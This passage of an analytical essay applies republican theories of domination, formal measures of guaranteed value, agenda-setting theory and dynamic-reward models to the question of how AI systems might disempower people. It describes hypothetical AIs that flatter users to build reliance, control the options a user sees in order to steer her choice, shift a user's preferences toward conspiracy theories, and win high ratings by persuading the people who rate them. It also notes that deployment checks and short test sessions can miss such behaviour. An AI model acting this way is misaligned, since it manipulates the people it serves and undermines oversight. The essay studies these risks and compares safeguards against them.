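### Who is able to interfere

Simpson argues that the theory makes freedom impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could do so alone. Even if all three are benevolent, the slave can do what he wants only with their joint permission. But in any society, some group of people could join forces to overpower any one person, so by this reasoning nobody who lives among others is free.

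Lovett and Pettit (2019) reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that a group can act together only if its members know of each other's willingness and share a plan. Any two people living near a jogger's route might be strong enough to attack her together. But even if both want to, they cannot do so while neither knows about the other, and asking strangers to join in a mugging is risky. By contrast, if the customers of a café in the segregated American South each knew that the others would help throw out a Black customer, they dominated that customer even if they did nothing.

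Pettit now distinguishes what is possible *for* an existing agent from the possibility *that* such an agent will come to exist. You are under the power of an agent that can already interfere with you, whereas one that might appear later is a risk, which matters in proportion to its probability.

AI systems may meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions more easily than a jogger's neighbours. Copies of one model are likely to respond similarly to the same situation, and the company that runs them could give them all the same instruction at once. Someone who relies on several such copies may therefore depend on only one agent.

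Lovett and Pettit say that an armed mugger who finds you alone in a park dominates you, but only for as long as the opportunity lasts. Gädeke (2019) asks whether he then dominates everyone he could shoot, and argues that domination depends on social structures and should be kept separate from such opportunistic power. An AI that runs a town's workshops under contract has power more like the master's, while an AI that happens to find a workshop unlocked is more like the mugger.

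According to *Being Free, Feeling Free*, other critics, who defend freedom as non-interference, say that somebody could always interfere, so freedom depends on how probable interference is. Lovett and Pettit agree that probability matters, but they distinguish the chance that the powerful party will want to interfere from the chance that it would succeed if it tried. Protecting someone against domination means reducing the chance of success, even if the powerful party is unlikely to want to interfere. A lock on the workshop door reduces an AI's chance of success, while training it to be kind reduces the chance that it will want to interfere.

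Keeping the two apart is useful in practice because engineers can test a lock by trying to break it, but they have no equally direct way to find out how an AI will behave in situations it has never met. Still, people have more to fear from an unreliable AI than from a reliable one with the same abilities, and Pettit agrees that they should worry more as hostility becomes more likely.

### What a person can guarantee

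Oberman turns non-domination into a formal measure. The person's power is a whole family of numbers, one for each goal u she might have:

W(u) = highest value of u she can secure, whatever the AI does.

This is her guaranteed value for that goal, and Oberman cites Pettit for using the worst case.

The table shows the woman's average W(u) over the same independent uniform rewards as before. Her scores in the last three cases equal her POWER against an AI that tries to thwart her.

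| Case | What she can guarantee | Average guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with her own tools | The best of four designs | 0.8 |
| Tool | The best of eight | 0.889 |
| Seizure | The best of two | 0.667 |
| Revocable service | The worst of eight | 0.111 |

Revocable service now scores far below Seizure because the thief in Seizure left her two designs that nobody can deny her. The score may seem harsh, since she gets whatever she asks for under Revocable service, but that service can be withdrawn.

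The order of the four cases does not depend on the distribution of goals because, whatever she wants, the best of eight designs is at least as good as the best of four, the best of four is at least as good as the best of two, and the best of two is at least as good as the worst of eight.

Oberman builds on a *partial order* of this kind. One position gives a person at least as much power as another if, from the first, she can bring about every future she could bring about from the second. Equivalently, she can do at least as well from the first position for every possible goal. Like Tarsney's comparison of lotteries, this order leaves many pairs unranked, such as being rich but housebound and being poor but able to travel. POWER and other single scores rank such pairs, but they never reverse a ranking that the partial order gives.

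Oberman instead measures the AI's power by how far it can move events from the person's *default course*, meaning what would happen without the AI. The distance is the largest difference the AI can make to the probability of any event, with later events counting for less. In Tool, the distance is 0 once the woman has the equipment, because the AI can no longer affect which design she makes. If she would certainly have made design 1 by herself, the distance in Revocable service is 1, because the AI can make sure she gets design 5. The measure counts helping and sabotage equally, which Oberman considers right for a measure of threat.

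Her guaranteed value falls when the AI becomes able to harm her, not when it does so. Suppose the AI in Seizure could have taken the tools for designs 3 and 4 at any time. Her guaranteed value would have been 0.667 all along, and the theft itself would not change it. Oberman therefore also defines an index of her total loss:

loss = damage already done to her situation + guaranteed value lost to the AI's influence − credit for an AI that treats her better than the worst case.

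If an AI always does what she would have done anyway, this index stays at zero, because the credit cancels the lost guarantee. The index is zero even though she could not make the AI resume if it stopped doing so.

### How reliance lowers the guarantee

Oberman applies these definitions to an AI that can only give advice. People can come to depend on such a system, even though it looks safe because they can always ignore it. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, the driver could not find the way without help.

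In the model, *reliance*, written ε (epsilon), is the probability that the person does what the advice says. Otherwise, she follows a plan of her own that takes no account of the message. Reliance changes from one round to the next:

ε next round = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here η (eta) is how strongly the AI's message builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε slows growth as reliance approaches 1. With η at 0.1 and no fading, reliance rises from zero to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 in the first three rounds, and reaches 0.65 after ten. If reliance also fades by 5% a round, it reaches about 0.54 by then and never passes two-thirds.

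Suppose the woman keeps the tools for all four of her designs but follows an AI's advice about which to make. At worst, the AI recommends the one she likes least, which is worth 0.2 to her on average. Her guaranteed value is then 0.8 × (1 − ε) + 0.2 × ε. After three rounds of growing reliance, it is about 0.64, already lower than after the theft in Seizure. After ten rounds, it is about 0.41.

Oberman proves that, in general, greater reliance never raises the person's guaranteed value for any goal, so it never raises any measure of her power that respects the partial order. The proof assumes what Oberman calls *echo*, that the AI can recommend anything the person could have done by herself. An AI with more influence can then offset the extra influence by recommending what she would have done anyway. It can therefore copy everything a less influential AI could do to her, including the worst,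 so her worst case cannot improve.

Echo is a realistic assumption for a chatbot, which can produce almost any text, but not for every tool. A calculator that can display only correct answers violates Echo, because it cannot recommend a wrong answer she might have reached by herself. The more she relies on it, the more certain she can be that her sums are right.

The theorem also limits how much she can lose. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to her, her guaranteed value falls by at most ε/(1 − γ)². This limit can be large even when reliance is small, because one bad turn can spoil many later rounds. With γ at 0.9, a reliance of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 5 out of a possible 10. With γ at 0.99 and a reliance of 0.01, the limit is the entire possible value of 100.

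### When it pays an AI to build reliance

An AI can build reliance without having power as a goal. Oberman considers an AI that is rewarded only by the user's approval in each round. A message that builds reliance, for instance by flattering the user, is slightly less useful than the best answer and lowers the AI's approval in that round by c. But a user who relies on the AI questions it less, so each unit of reliance adds α (alpha) to the approval the AI gets in every later round.

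If reliance starts at zero and does not fade, one such message adds αη to each later round, which is worth γαη/(1 − γ) in total. This is more than the cost c if

γ > c/(αη + c).

With c and η at 0.1 and α at 1, the threshold for γ is 0.5. An AI with γ at 0.45 always gives the best answer. An AI with γ at 0.55 sends two reliance-building messages, which raise reliance to 0.19. It then stops because a third would add too little. An AI with γ at 0.9 keeps sending them until reliance is at least 0.89.

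The example whose result changes between fifteen and sixteen rounds uses a slower growth rate, with η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95. A reliance-building message in the first round still causes a loss of 0.1. In a fifteen-round session, it adds 0.01 in each of the fourteen later rounds, or about 0.097 in total after discounting. A sixteenth round raises that total to about 0.102, which exceeds the loss.

The incentive changes more than the harm does. In the sixteen-round session, the AI gains only from the first such message, which raises reliance to just 0.01. If the relationship had no time limit, the same AI would send 64 of them and raise reliance to about 0.47. Tests in short sessions could therefore miss an AI that would make people dependent over a year.

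All this assumes that approval rises with reliance. If α were zero, the AI would have no reason to build reliance at any γ.

### Which safeguards limit the loss

Oberman compares three safeguards: a check when the AI is first deployed, a permanent cap on reliance, and a regular wipe that returns reliance to a starting level.

| Safeguard | Limits the loss of guaranteed value? | Removes the incentive to build reliance? | Undoes past damage? |
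|---|---|---|---|
| One check at deployment | No | No | No |
| Permanent cap | Yes | Not if the cap leaves room for a reliance-building message | No |
| Regular wipe | Not in general | Yes, if sessions are short enough | No |

The AI fails the deployment check only if some message could change the person's behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. No message ever could, so the AI always passes, even as her reliance grows.

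Capping a person's reliance on an AI limits her loss at each moment, but damage can still accumulate. Suppose a hostile AI has a 5% chance in each round of talking her into a bad situation she can't get out of. After fifty rounds, she has only about an 8% chance of having avoided it, even though her reliance never went above 0.05.

A wipe makes it pointless to build reliance that will soon disappear. If sessions last fifteen rounds, the AI in the example has no reason to start building it. But an AI that had some other motive and could build reliance at a rate of 0.1 a round could reach 0.77 before the session ended.

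The cap limits good advice along with bad, and the wipe deletes the memory that makes an assistant useful. Oberman adds that the people who enforce a cap are likely to use AI themselves, so their judgement may not stay independent of it.

The model leaves out several things that could change these results. Reliance depends only on how the AI words its messages, not on whether its advice was good, whereas a real driver who keeps getting lost will probably stop listening. The person in the model also cannot use advice as evidence. A real driver might infer from a suggested odd turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can do this is guaranteed at least as much as the person in the model, but leaves open whether this guarantee always falls as reliance grows. A single number for reliance also cannot describe someone who trusts an AI about cooking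 but not about money. The model also assumes, however, that the person's skills never fade, which understates her loss.

Some evidence suggests that people do rely on AI in this way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that some users treated the AI as an authority and others apparently copied its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, though the reasons are uncertain. This rise fits Oberman's account but does not test it, because the model predicts that reliance grows within one relationship, and a rise across all users could reflect new users or new uses.

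### Doctors, power grids and ways out

People depend on surgeons who could kill them and on power companies that could cut them off. In many cases, this dependence does not count as disempowering even under a measure that assumes the worst, because the measure compares a person's worst case with what she could have had alone. A patient who will certainly die without an operation gives up almost nothing by trusting a surgeon, since the worst the surgeon could do is what would have happened anyway. A furniture maker who connects her workshop to the grid can still count on making what she could make before, unless she sells her hand tools.

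The answer also depends on whom we include in the worst case. If it covered everyone else acting together, Simpson's objection would apply again, because her neighbours could jointly take her tools and her guaranteed value would be low before any AI arrived. Oberman's worst case covers only the AI. Suppose she gives up her tools but can order from two AI services, and either will make any design if the other refuses. Her average guaranteed value is 0.889 if only one of them could turn against her, and 0.111 if both could at once. Lovett and Pettit's conditions help us decide which figure to use. Two services that run on the same model are closer to a single opponent than two with different models and owners.

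Pettit distinguishes depending on another's will from depending on things in general. A storm that brings down the power lines doesn't dominate anyone, and a powerful organisation doesn't necessarily do so either. In his example, a team of life-savers on a beach would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some republicans hold that power stops being arbitrary when reliable and well-known rules control it, while others hold that the people affected must control it themselves. A power company that must by law supply anyone who pays has little arbitrary power on the first view, and also on the second if its customers have a say in the law.

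Oberman's formula doesn't include such rules, because it lets the AI send any message, but they are easy to add. Suppose a court or a technical lock would enforce the woman's order with probability q even if the AI tried to defy it. Her average guaranteed value in Revocable service becomes 0.889q + 0.111(1 − q), which is better than keeping her tools if q is above about 0.89. Unlike the similar thresholds for POWER and empowerment, which concerned how likely the AI was to obey, this one concerns how likely she is to get her design if the AI disobeys. Lovett and Pettit say protection should raise that probability.

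She could also keep a way out. If she keeps her tools and can refuse the AI's design before it is final, her guaranteed value is still 0.8, and she gets 0.889 as long as the AI obeys. Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, also considers inequalities of power less objectionable when people can readily escape them. But a right to leave is worth only as much as what she can go back to. If she had sold her tools, the right would be worth nothing. If she needed ten steps to set up her workshop again, with γ at 0.99, her guaranteed value would be about 0.72. If she had relied on the AI for so long that she forgot how to make two of her four designs, it would be 0.667, the same as if the AI had taken the tools.

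Some forms of dependence, such as children's dependence on their parents, have no good way out, and few people would want a family life in which parents had no discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that non-domination is one good among others, and that laws protecting children reduced their parents' arbitrary power without destroying families. Similarly, a low guaranteed value is a reason to look for checks that would raise it, even when the dependence is worth having.

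## Control over the menu of options

In Revocable service, the AI could impose any design on the woman. In Menu control, the AI selects four of the eight designs, and she chooses freely among those four. Political scientists call this agenda control and have studied it mostly in committees and elections.

### Issues that never come up

Dahl and his colleagues ranked senators by how they voted, so an issue that never reached a vote could not affect the ranking. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that people also exercise power by keeping issues from being decided. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called this *nondecision-making* and described it as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

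Their example comes from a study of a small town whose school administrators had serious complaints. They kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. Nobody overruled the administrators, and a list of the town's decisions would show no conflict.

One objection is that nobody can observe a nondecision, because it is something that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz reply that researchers can still observe the grievance and the rules and values that work against it. But Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed out that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, and argued that the necessary data were hard or impossible to get. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) adds that the concept does not separate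 covert control of the agenda from a general bias in the community.

The data problem is partly easier with AI. A town has no record of complaints that nobody raised, but an AI system that generates eight designs and shows four can log the other four, and that log can expose covert control. It can't expose a general bias, because it covers only designs that the AI considered. If training made the AI unlikely to come up with designs 5 to 8, they would not appear in the log, and only someone who already knew of them would notice that they were missing.

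### Choosing the order of votes

An agenda-setter can sometimes decide the result without leaving anything out. Suppose three partners in a workshop vote on what to make next, and rank the options as follows:

| Partner | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Chair | Table | Shelf |
| Ben | Table | Shelf | Chair |
| Cleo | Shelf | Chair | Table |

The chair beats the table by two votes to one, the table beats the shelf, and the shelf beats the chair. This is a *majority cycle*, in which a majority would prefer something else whatever the group chooses. If the partners vote on two options and then put the winner against the remaining one, the option that enters last always wins. For example, the chair beats the table and then loses to the shelf. Whoever sets the order can therefore pick the winner.

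The setter can still get any of the three options when the partners look ahead. If the shelf enters last, Ada can see that a vote for the chair will lead to the shelf, her worst option, so she votes for the table, which wins both rounds. If the partners all vote this way, the other two orders produce the shelf and the chair.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options vary along several dimensions, such as a budget's spending on schools and on roads, these majority cycles generally extend to almost the whole range of options. A series of majority votes can then lead from almost any option to almost any other. The theorem requires only that a continuous utility function can represent each person's preferences, and that no two people's preferences coincide locally.

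McKelvey adds that the votes can even end at an option that everyone likes less than another available one. Suppose the partners could also make a badly finished shelf, which each of them ranks just below the good shelf. The setter starts with the good shelf, which loses to the table. The table then loses to the chair. The chair loses to the badly finished shelf because Ben and Cleo prefer any shelf to a chair. All three partners prefer the good shelf to this result, but they eliminated it in the first vote.

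Partners who looked ahead would avoid this and end up with the table. In models with many options, a setter can also lead a group towards the centre of its members' views much more easily than away from it, so real agendas probably give a setter less control than the theorem allows.

This kind of control does not work on one person with consistent preferences. If the AI showed the woman all eight designs two at a time, and she kept the better one each time, she would end up with her favourite whatever the order. To control what a single person gets, the AI has to leave something out. But an AI that ran meetings for a family or a company could decide the outcome without removing any options, so a count of the group's options would show no loss.

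### Take it or leave it

A setter who can make only one offer may still have a lot of power if the alternative is bad enough. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal analysed this in 1978. Suppose a school board wants the largest budget it can get, and voters can only accept or reject its proposal. If they reject it, the budget returns to a fixed fallback level. The voter in the middle wants to spend 5 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending.

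| Fallback (millions) | Most the voter will accept (millions) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 0 | 10 |

If the fallback is zero, the board gets twice what the voter wants, and the voter freely agrees to it. The board can extract more when the fallback is worse for the voter.

The same holds for the woman. Suppose the AI can make any of the eight designs, knows what she wants, and has unrelated preferences of its own about which design she ends up with. It offers to make one design, and if she refuses, she gets her fallback. With independent uniform rewards for both, the averages are:

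| Her fallback | Her result | The AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| The best of four designs, with her own tools | 0.844 | 0.605 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.889 |

Without any offer, she would average 0.8 with her own tools, and the AI would average 0.5. If she keeps her tools, both gain, because she accepts only designs she likes better than the ones she can make. If she has sold her tools, she accepts whatever the AI likes best and does worse than she did working alone with them.

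### Why simple axioms lead to counting

Economists who study freedom of choice have tried to rank menus directly, without modelling who sets them. The best-known result is a theorem by Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. As Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, sets it out, the theorem imposes three conditions on any consistent ranking of menus by how much freedom they offer:

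1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they rank against each other.

The only ranking that meets all three orders menus by how many options they contain. With the eight designs, for example, a menu with only design 1 ranks equal to a menu with only design 5. Adding designs 2, 3 and 4 to both leaves them equal, so {1, 2, 3, 4} ranks equal to {5, 2, 3, 4}. Swapping 2 for 6, 3 for 7 and 4 for 8 in the same way shows that {1, 2, 3, 4} also ranks equal to {5, 6, 7, 8}. The woman's original four designs therefore offer the same amount of freedom as the other four, whatever she thinks of them.

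Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". The economist Amartya Sen objected that the extent of someone's freedom depends on how she values her options. A choice among three things she finds dreadful surely gives her less freedom than a choice among three she finds excellent. On this view, the problem starts with the first condition, which treats having only the option she most wants as no better than having only the option she most dislikes.

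Heitzig and Potham adopt a similar condition, which is why their measure of individual power gives any four designs the same score.

Other rankings give up some of this neutrality. A later rule by Pattanaik and Xu, which Ryan also describes, groups similar options and counts the groups. If designs 5 to 8 were all stools and designs 1 to 4 were a stool, a table, a bed and a desk, the AI's swap would leave her with one group instead of four. The rule would also stop forty colours of design 2 from counting as forty designs. But it would still count four very different designs as four groups even if she disliked all of them.

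Another rule ranks a menu only by the option the person likes best. A menu therefore ranks lower whenever the AI withholds her favourite. However, a menu with only her favourite ranks as high as one with all eight designs, so by this rule she would lose nothing if the AI made the choice for her and guessed right.

*Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010) develops a way of ranking menus that falls between counting options and the best-option rule. The analyst lists the preferences a person might have. One menu ranks at least as high as another if, under each listed preference, it contains an option at least as good as everything on the other menu. If we know only that the woman's favourite is design 1, 2 or 3, her original menu ranks above designs 5 to 8. If she might have any preferences at all, neither menu ranks above the other. Depending on the list, the ranking can reproduce either counting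 or the best-option rule.

POWER can use the same kind of knowledge. Suppose she wants only one of the eight designs, which is design 1 with probability 0.65 and each of the other seven with probability 0.05. Her POWER is then 0.8 if she can choose among designs 1 to 4 and 0.2 if she can choose among designs 5 to 8. With independent uniform rewards, it is 0.8 for either set.

### Computing the case

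The loss in Menu control depends on how the AI chooses the four designs. In every row of the table below, she has four options, 2 bits of empowerment, 2 bits of individual power and a single-agent POWER of 0.8. The table shows the average reward she actually gets when rewards are independent and uniform. The AI knows what she wants in every row except the second.

| How the AI chooses the menu | Her average result |
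|---|---|
| Always includes her favourite | 0.889 |
| Ignores her wants | 0.8 |
| Leaves out her favourite and picks four of the rest at random | 0.711 |
| Steers her to the design it prefers itself | 0.667 |
| Leaves out her four favourites | 0.444 |

From lowest to highest, her eight rewards average 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 8/9. If the AI leaves out her four favourites, she gets her fifth choice, which averages 4/9.

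Even an AI that isn't hostile, but has its own preferences about her designs, can leave her with 0.667, as the theft in Seizure did. To get her to choose her fifth favourite, it offers that design along with the three she likes least. It can get her to choose any of her top five this way, even though she chooses freely from four options each time.

If we can predict how the AI will choose, the multi-agent version of POWER gives the figures in the table. Oberman's guaranteed value instead assumes the worst menu and gives 0.444 in every row, because each of these AIs could have left out her four favourites. The gap between a random menu and the worst menu is much wider for short menus than for long ones:

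| Designs on the menu | Designs the AI can get her to choose | Average with a random menu | Average with the worst menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.444 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.778 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.889 |

With one design on the menu, the AI is simply imposing it, and her guaranteed value is the same as in Revocable service.

A larger catalogue makes the difference much greater. Suppose there are 1,000 designs and the AI shows her 20. Measured by the number of options, she is five times better off than when she had four. A random menu of 20 would be worth about 0.95 to her, but the worst menu would be worth only 0.02, and she is unlikely to look through the other 980 designs to find out which kind she has.

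The AI can do this much damage only if it knows what she wants. The AI that Heitzig and Potham design forms no beliefs about people's actual goals, so it could leave out her favourite options only by accident, but it also can't make sure they are included.

How the AI learns what she wants also matters. Suppose it removes the four designs she looks at longest. If she knows this, she can stare at the four she likes least and get her favourite. Single-agent POWER assumes that she follows the best policy for each goal, so it would give a score of 0.889, even though someone who looked at the designs normally would get 0.444. She can't protect herself this way if the AI infers what she wants from past purchases, because she can't change them.

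### What makes a shortlist different

People would often rather have a shorter menu than read 1,000 descriptions. Heitzig and Potham's measure can be higher for a shorter menu because people make mistakes with long ones. If a person is choosing among eight designs, an AI that always includes her favourite in a list of four gives her the same average result as one that shows her all eight, with less reading.

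However, the helpful AI and the hostile one both learn what she wants, choose four designs and withhold four. An AI could switch between helpful and hostile behavior without changing the length of the menu, and she might not notice. Her results are better with the helpful AI, but her guaranteed value is 0.444 with either. To raise the guarantee, she needs some control over the menu that the AI cannot override.

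| What she can do | Average guaranteed value |
|---|---|
| Only choose from the AI's four | 0.444 |
| Have one of the four places filled at random from the designs the AI did not pick | 0.667 |
| Add any of designs 1 to 4, which she already knows | 0.8 |
| Send the menu back and see the other four one step later, with γ = 0.9 | at least 0.8 |
| Add any of the eight designs | 0.889 |

**Adding options.** If she knows about every design, the right to add any of them removes the AI's control completely, because she can always ask for her favourite. If she knows only designs 1 to 4, from her own workshop, she is guaranteed what she could make before, but the AI still controls her access to the rest.

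**Seeing what the AI left out.** If she knows about the missing designs, she can discover that the AI is withholding things she wants, and then complain or use another service. This knowledge does not raise her guarantee if she can't have the designs. If she can have them after a delay, her only loss comes from the wait. With a large catalogue, she would learn more from a random sample of the omissions than from a complete list, which would be useless to her.

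She loses very little if one place on the menu goes to a random design. A helpful AI can still include her favourite among the other three, so she still averages 0.889. If the AI is hostile, she gets 0.667 instead of 0.444. This works only if something other than the AI draws the random design, and draws it from a full list. It also helps much less when the catalogue is large and she likes only a few of its designs.

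**Changing the filter.** If she tells the AI to show her the four cheapest designs, and can check that it did, the AI no longer decides what is on the menu. She sets the terms of the restriction, as does the man in Pettit's example who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet. Even if price has nothing to do with what she likes, her favorite of the four is worth 0.8 on average. An instruction such as "show me the four I would like best" protects her less, because only the AI can tell whether it followed the instruction.

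All these protections help someone less if she has learned about furniture only from the AI's menus. She can't ask for a design she has never seen, and she may not think to ask for a filter that would find it.

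## Influence on what people want and believe

A woman who has learned about furniture only from an AI's menus may come to want only what those menus contain. In Changed wants, the AI influences her more directly by leading her to want design 5.

### Consent that someone else has shaped

In *Power*, Lukes (2005) describes getting other people to have the desires you want them to have as the "supreme exercise of power." Shaping what people want leaves them with nothing to complain about, so the powerful don't have to keep complaints off the agenda. According to *Lukes on power* (2010), Lukes thought that Dahl's school and its critics Bachrach and Baratz both found power only where people were in conflict, and so wrongly assumed that power requires conflict. Lukes also looks for *latent conflict*, in which the interests of the powerful clash with the "real interests" of people who may not know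 their own interests.

One objection is that somebody has to decide what those real interests are. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013) describes this as one of the main criticisms of Lukes, who defines real interests as what people would want if they were free of the other party's power. An observer who dislikes what people want can always blame their wants on someone's power, and those people can hardly prove the observer wrong. Even easy cases require assumptions. Informed people would surely rather not breathe poisoned air, but Lukes concedes that this assumes they would not lose their jobs if the air were cleaner.

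One reply is to look for deception. In the second edition, Lukes describes false consciousness as the result of a power to mislead, for instance through censorship or false information. An observer can check whether the information was false without knowing anyone's real interests. This test would detect an AI that lied about design 5, but not one that showed her flattering pictures of it every day.

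Another reply comes from work on *adaptive preferences*, which are wants that people have adjusted to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen argues that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want very little, so their contentment is weak evidence that they are doing well. An observer can test for this by giving people more options and seeing whether their wants change. The test doesn't help in Changed wants, where all eight designs are already open to the woman, though it would help if she had spent years choosing from only a few options.

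A third approach is to ask whether she would accept the way her wants changed if she understood it. This lets her judge the change herself, but the AI may have changed her opinion of its methods too. People also can't always judge the process in advance. A child who hates piano lessons may be grateful for them at twenty, and the teacher has changed what the child wants at least as much as the AI changed what the woman wants.

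### Why measures over all goals miss the change

Most of the measures so far give Changed wants the same score as Tool, and they do so by design. POWER, Heitzig and Potham's individual power and Oberman's guaranteed value all start from a list of numbers,

V₁, V₂, V₃, …,

where V₁ is how well she could do *if* she had goal 1, V₂ how well she could do if she had goal 2, and so on. The list doesn't show which goal she actually has. If the AI changes it from goal 3 to goal 5, every number stays the same. With all eight designs open and beyond the AI's reach, her average guaranteed value is 0.889, as in Tool. Empowerment ignores goals, so it can't change either.

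An AI that maximises such a measure gains nothing by making her easier to please. But the measure also gives it no reason to avoid changing what she wants when that would serve another goal, such as selling design 5.

Effective empowerment detects the change, but it gives the same score of zero to someone who freely settled on one design. To tell the two people apart, a measure has to compare what each person wanted at different times.

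Suppose the AI has swapped her original favourite with design 5, so that she now values design 5 as highly as she used to value the other. With independent uniform rewards, the average value of ending up with design 5 is as follows:

| Wants used as the standard | Average value of design 5 |
|---|---|
| Her initial wants | 0.5 |
| Her current wants | 0.889 |
| Her reflective wants, if she is equally likely to side with either | 0.694 |

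She has lost a great deal if we judge by her initial wants. But that standard also counts good teaching as harm, because the figures would be the same if a course in furniture history had led her to love design 5. Her current wants imply no loss, but an AI that maximised a score based on them would have a reason to change her wants whenever that was easier than satisfying them. Reflective wants, meaning what she would want after learning the facts and thinking it over, seem the fairest standard. They are also the hardest to observe, so the objection to Lukes applies here too.

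### Rewards that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into a formal model. Their *dynamic reward* MDP adds a variable θ (theta) to the usual states, actions and probabilities. It stands for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she judges what the AI does, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change θ as well as the state of the world:

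P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action).

Each θ has its own reward function, so a person can score the same action differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Each version of Bob scores the AI's actions as follows:

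| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, doing nothing totals 10 + 10 = 20, while showing conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 30 and showing them totals 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist even though he objects at the start, and he will approve afterwards.

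Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for the AI. They apply them to Bob and to two other people:

- Derek dreams of being a poet but isn't pursuing it. The AI could push him into it, and he would then dislike the life.
- A user of a news service enjoys clickbait at first but becomes disillusioned with the recommendations after seeing it.

| Objective | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek | News user |
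|---|---|---|---|
| *Real-time reward*: judge each step by the person's wants at that step | Influences him | Leaves him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| *Final reward*: judge everything by the wants the person ends up with | Influences him | Pushes him, then stops at the last step | News |
| *Initial reward*: judge everything by the wants the person starts with | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
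| *Natural shifts reward*: judge by the wants the person would have had if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| *Constrained real-time reward*: as real-time, but the AI may not alter how the person's wants develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| *Myopic reward*: consider only the present step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait until the user is disillusioned |
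| *Privileged reward*: judge by one set of wants that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| *ParetoUD*: act only if every version of the person does at least as well as with no AI | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Final reward permits the most influence. In Bob's case, it favours showing him conspiracy theories even if there is only one step, because it counts only the opinion he holds after the AI has influenced him.

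Under initial reward, the AI gains nothing by changing the wants it will be judged on, but satisfying those wants can still change them as a side effect. Derek's original self rates becoming a poet highly, so the AI pushes him to become one and keeps him a poet even though he is miserable. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his wants, the same objective would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

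Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid unwanted influence in all three cases, and they do it mostly by stopping the AI from acting. ParetoUD allows influence only if no version of the person objects, and then picks a policy that no other permitted policy improves on. A student who finds algebra pointless would therefore block the lessons that might change that opinion. The constrained objective would rule out those lessons even if the student wanted them, because they would change how the student's wants develop.

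Several common training methods resemble the riskier objectives. Recommender systems that maximise total clicks come close to real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at the time. Language models often learn from people who rate a response after reading it, which resembles final reward. A model can then earn high ratings by persuading the rater that its response was good, through flattery, a confident tone or leaving things out.

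Shortening the AI's planning horizon is an imperfect fix. It would protect Bob, because an AI that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to influence him. But clickbait earns reward immediately and does its harm later, so a short horizon encourages it. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They also prove a result about long horizons for a class of models where the person's wants can change only once and permanently. In these models, if the new wants allow a higher average reward, real-time reward always favours influence once the horizon is long enough.

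The most important result for measuring power is that any formula that uses only the structure of this model must treat some cases alike even though many people would judge them differently. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Her scores are the same as Bob's: 10 and −100 while she is tired, and −100 and 100 once she has energy. Yet many people would approve of the AI nudging Diana and disapprove of it influencing Bob.

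So no such formula can separate teaching from manipulation in every case. But this result depends on the model leaving out whether the AI's claims were true, whether Diana had asked for the nudges last week, and whether either person could easily change back. A richer model could include these facts, though Carroll and colleagues reply that a designer is unlikely to capture everything that matters. They suggest letting reward functions score changes in θ directly, so that a person could say which kinds of influence they accept. Bob could then object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, as well as to seeing the material. But the influenced Bob might score the same change highly, so the designer would still have to choose between Bob's scores before and after the influence.

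### Learning someone's wants without steering them

An AI that has to learn what a person wants may be able to affect the answer. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define two properties of a *learning process* that would prevent this. A learning process is a rule that assigns each goal a probability of being the right one, given everything the AI has done and observed.

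The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle the right goal and the AI's actions only help it discover those facts:

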